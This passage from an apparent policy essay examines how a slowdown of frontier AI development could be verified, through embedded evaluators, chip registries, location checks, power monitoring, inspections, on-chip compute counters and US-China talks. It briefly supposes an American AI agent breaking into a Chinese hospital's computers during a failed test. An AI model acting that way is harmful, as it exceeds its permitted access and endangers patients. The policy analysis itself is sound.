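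Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He thinks they usually lead Chinese developers by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of that lead. The delay shows that Anthropic will give up some time without an agreement, but there is little sign that its competitors have slowed too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It had probably trained them before or soon after Amodei's first essay, so the releases do not show what Google will do next.

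Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, says evaluators still lack full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators paid by the developer also have the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the companies they audit. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, says Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

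### Which promises outsiders could check

How easily anyone can verify a slowdown depends on what the developers promise.

| Promise | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Not to release a new model before March | Anyone |
| Not to buy more than 100,000 new chips this year | Chipmakers, resellers and customs offices |
| Not to start a large training run before January | The data centre's owner, or an evaluator inside the developer |
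| Not to use a new model for AI research for 60 days | An evaluator with access to the developer's internal records |

The last promise is the hardest to check from outside. If a developer switches its agents from answering customers' questions to improving its next model, the chips stay where they are and may use about the same amount of electricity. A cloud provider would notice little unless it could inspect the workload.

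The New Indian Express used this problem to criticise the third step of Amodei's plan. That step has four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. Satellites cannot count improvements to a model the way they could count the missiles that SALT limited. The article also cited the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

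The criticism holds for satellites, but an agreement could limit things that are easier to count, such as chips or total training compute, and use embedded evaluators for the rest. Competing American companies might accept the same evaluators. China would be much less likely to admit people chosen by an American company, so an agreement with China would have to rely more on physical evidence.

### Checks by chipmakers, power companies and inspectors

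In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. A "near-term" method needs more engineering but no fundamental research. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, not on trials.

| Check | Who would operate it | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Chip designers, with trusted servers in known places | Near-term in software, while versions that resist tampering need research |
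| Reports of chip transfers | Chipmakers, resellers and customs offices | Customs data usable now, a chip registry near-term |
| Power monitoring | Power companies and data-centre owners | Usable now to find large sites, near-term to identify AI work |
| Inspection | Governments or an international body | Usable now |

**Chip designers** could check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. A government might build equipment to fake the replies, though nobody has shown that this would work on a large scale. A more basic weakness is that a developer could break an agreement without moving its chips. For example, a location check would not detect that a developer had started training a new model in November after promising to wait until January.

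**Chipmakers and resellers** could report every sale to a registry that follows each chip until someone destroys it. The registry would be fairly easy to start, because fewer than two dozen factories could make the necessary chips in 2023. It would fail if owners resold chips without reporting it. Border guards can't detect smuggled chips by their radiation, as they can with nuclear material. Customs records can reveal suspicious trade through third countries, but usually only after the chips have moved.

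**Power companies** already measure how much electricity a data centre uses. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The frontier training run in the earlier worked example needed about 96,000 chips. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would need about 134,000 kilowatts, roughly 900 times as much as BLOOM. Infrared cameras could detect the heat from a site of that size even if its owner had not declared it.

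Electricity use does not show whether the site is training AI, though, because climate simulations and other scientific work can produce similar readings. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training, so an unusual reading would be a reason to inspect a site but weak evidence of a violation.

**Inspectors** could compare a data centre with its owner's declaration. Suppose that 5 per cent of the declared chips are fakes. An inspector who tests 60 chips at random has a probability of

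1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

of finding at least one. The inspector would have to make each chip perform a calculation, because a label is easy to copy. This would not reveal a second data centre that the owner had never declared. Inspections also take a lot of staff and cannot monitor a site continuously. The most demanding kind, which would combine surprise visits with destructive tests of sample chips, is not yet practical.

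The checks are more useful together. A registry might show that a company bought 100,000 chips, while the location check shows only 80,000 in its declared data centres and power readings show heavy electricity use at an undeclared site nearby. Inspectors would then know where to look. If the chips are rented, the cloud provider could also estimate how much computing each customer did.

Developers could not set up most of this alone. Ansari considered industry self-regulation the most limited of four settings for these tools, because it leaves out anything that requires new hardware or coordination between firms. OpenAI, for example, can open its offices to an evaluator, but it can't make Nvidia register every chip or order a power company to report on a competitor.

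### The international regimes proposed in 2025

Some researchers had proposed much stronger arrangements in 2025. Haydn Belfield proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a treaty on advanced chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues suggested a "Global Compute Pause Button", with chips that count their own calculations and stop when they reach a limit. In a related design, when a chip's licence expired, the chip would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

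These proposals would address the main weakness of location and power checks by measuring the computing itself. The counters that do this would take up little space on the chip. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

But no working prototype existed in April 2026. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years before enough chips had the counters. If work started in January 2027, the counters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. Ansari thinks the concentration of chipmaking in a few countries, which makes it possible to require such hardware, could weaken by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

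The counters might therefore arrive just in time or too late. They would be too late for the danger Amodei expects within 6 to 12 months. A slowdown in 2027 would have to rely on evaluators, existing records, power readings and inspections.

Chips that someone can switch off remotely also create a political problem, because few countries would want to depend on hardware that the United States could disable. One suggested solution is that a majority of a group of governments would have to agree before a chip could be switched off, but nobody has worked out the details.

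### Agreements between governments

Finland and Norway led the 21 September declaration on controlling frontier AI, which neither the United States nor China signed. Singapore's proposed reporting pilot grew out of the declaration.

Governments outside the United States and China could still build part of a verification system. They could require data centres on their territory to declare their chips and power use, train inspectors and compare results. These steps would make it harder for a developer to avoid American limits by moving its training abroad, but would reveal little about training inside the United States.

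On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a series of talks with China and a shared channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

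Amodei welcomed the channel, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, for example, the US government could explain that it was a failed test and not an attack. But the channel is for incidents, so it would not show either country how quickly the other was improving its models. In June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that verifying a slowdown would be harder than verifying traditional arms control, according to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?*.

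### Whether China would catch up

Many opponents fear that a slowdown would help whoever stayed out of it. Amodei shares some of this concern and opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Amodei therefore wants to combine a slowdown with tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation.

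The lead limits how long American developers could wait. Two waiting periods of 60 to 90 days in a year would total 120 to 180 days, which could use up almost all of a six-month lead if progress stopped completely. Staff could continue their research with older models, so the lead would shrink by less than that, but nobody can estimate the loss well without knowing how much each new model speeds up the development of the next.

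An article in The New Indian Express pointed out a tension in asking China to cooperate while trying to widen the lead over it. The article described a mathematical model of a race between two countries, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind it uses the time to catch up. In the model, the second country stops doing this when it becomes more worried about a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips.

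If the model is right, sharing incident evidence with China could do more for a slowdown than another chip restriction. Some of that evidence could be shared through the new channel. But the model does not establish how persuasive Chinese officials would find American reports about the dangers of American products, especially while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. Chip controls can also gain time even if they do not change China's position.

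### Who would control the pace

The American Conservative argued that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, because large companies can afford regulations that would ruin a new competitor. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection and also complained that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it.

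The danger to small companies depends on how the rules are written. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar law would not delay a start-up that was still catching up, and could even help it by holding back the leaders. Requirements for evaluators, audits and risk reports would be more of a burden, and a start-up would face them just as it became a serious rival. Governments could reduce this burden by charging each developer a fee based on its revenue and using the money to pay the evaluators, which would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine.

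Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. With a chip registry, a government would know who owned large amounts of compute, and a hostile government could use that information against critics or foreign competitors. The risk is real, since a court found that part of the Defense Department's campaign against Anthropic was illegal punishment for criticism. But the US government stopped Anthropic's models in June without any law on slowing AI. A law could at least require officials to publish their reasons, set an end date for each delay and give developers a quick appeal to a court.
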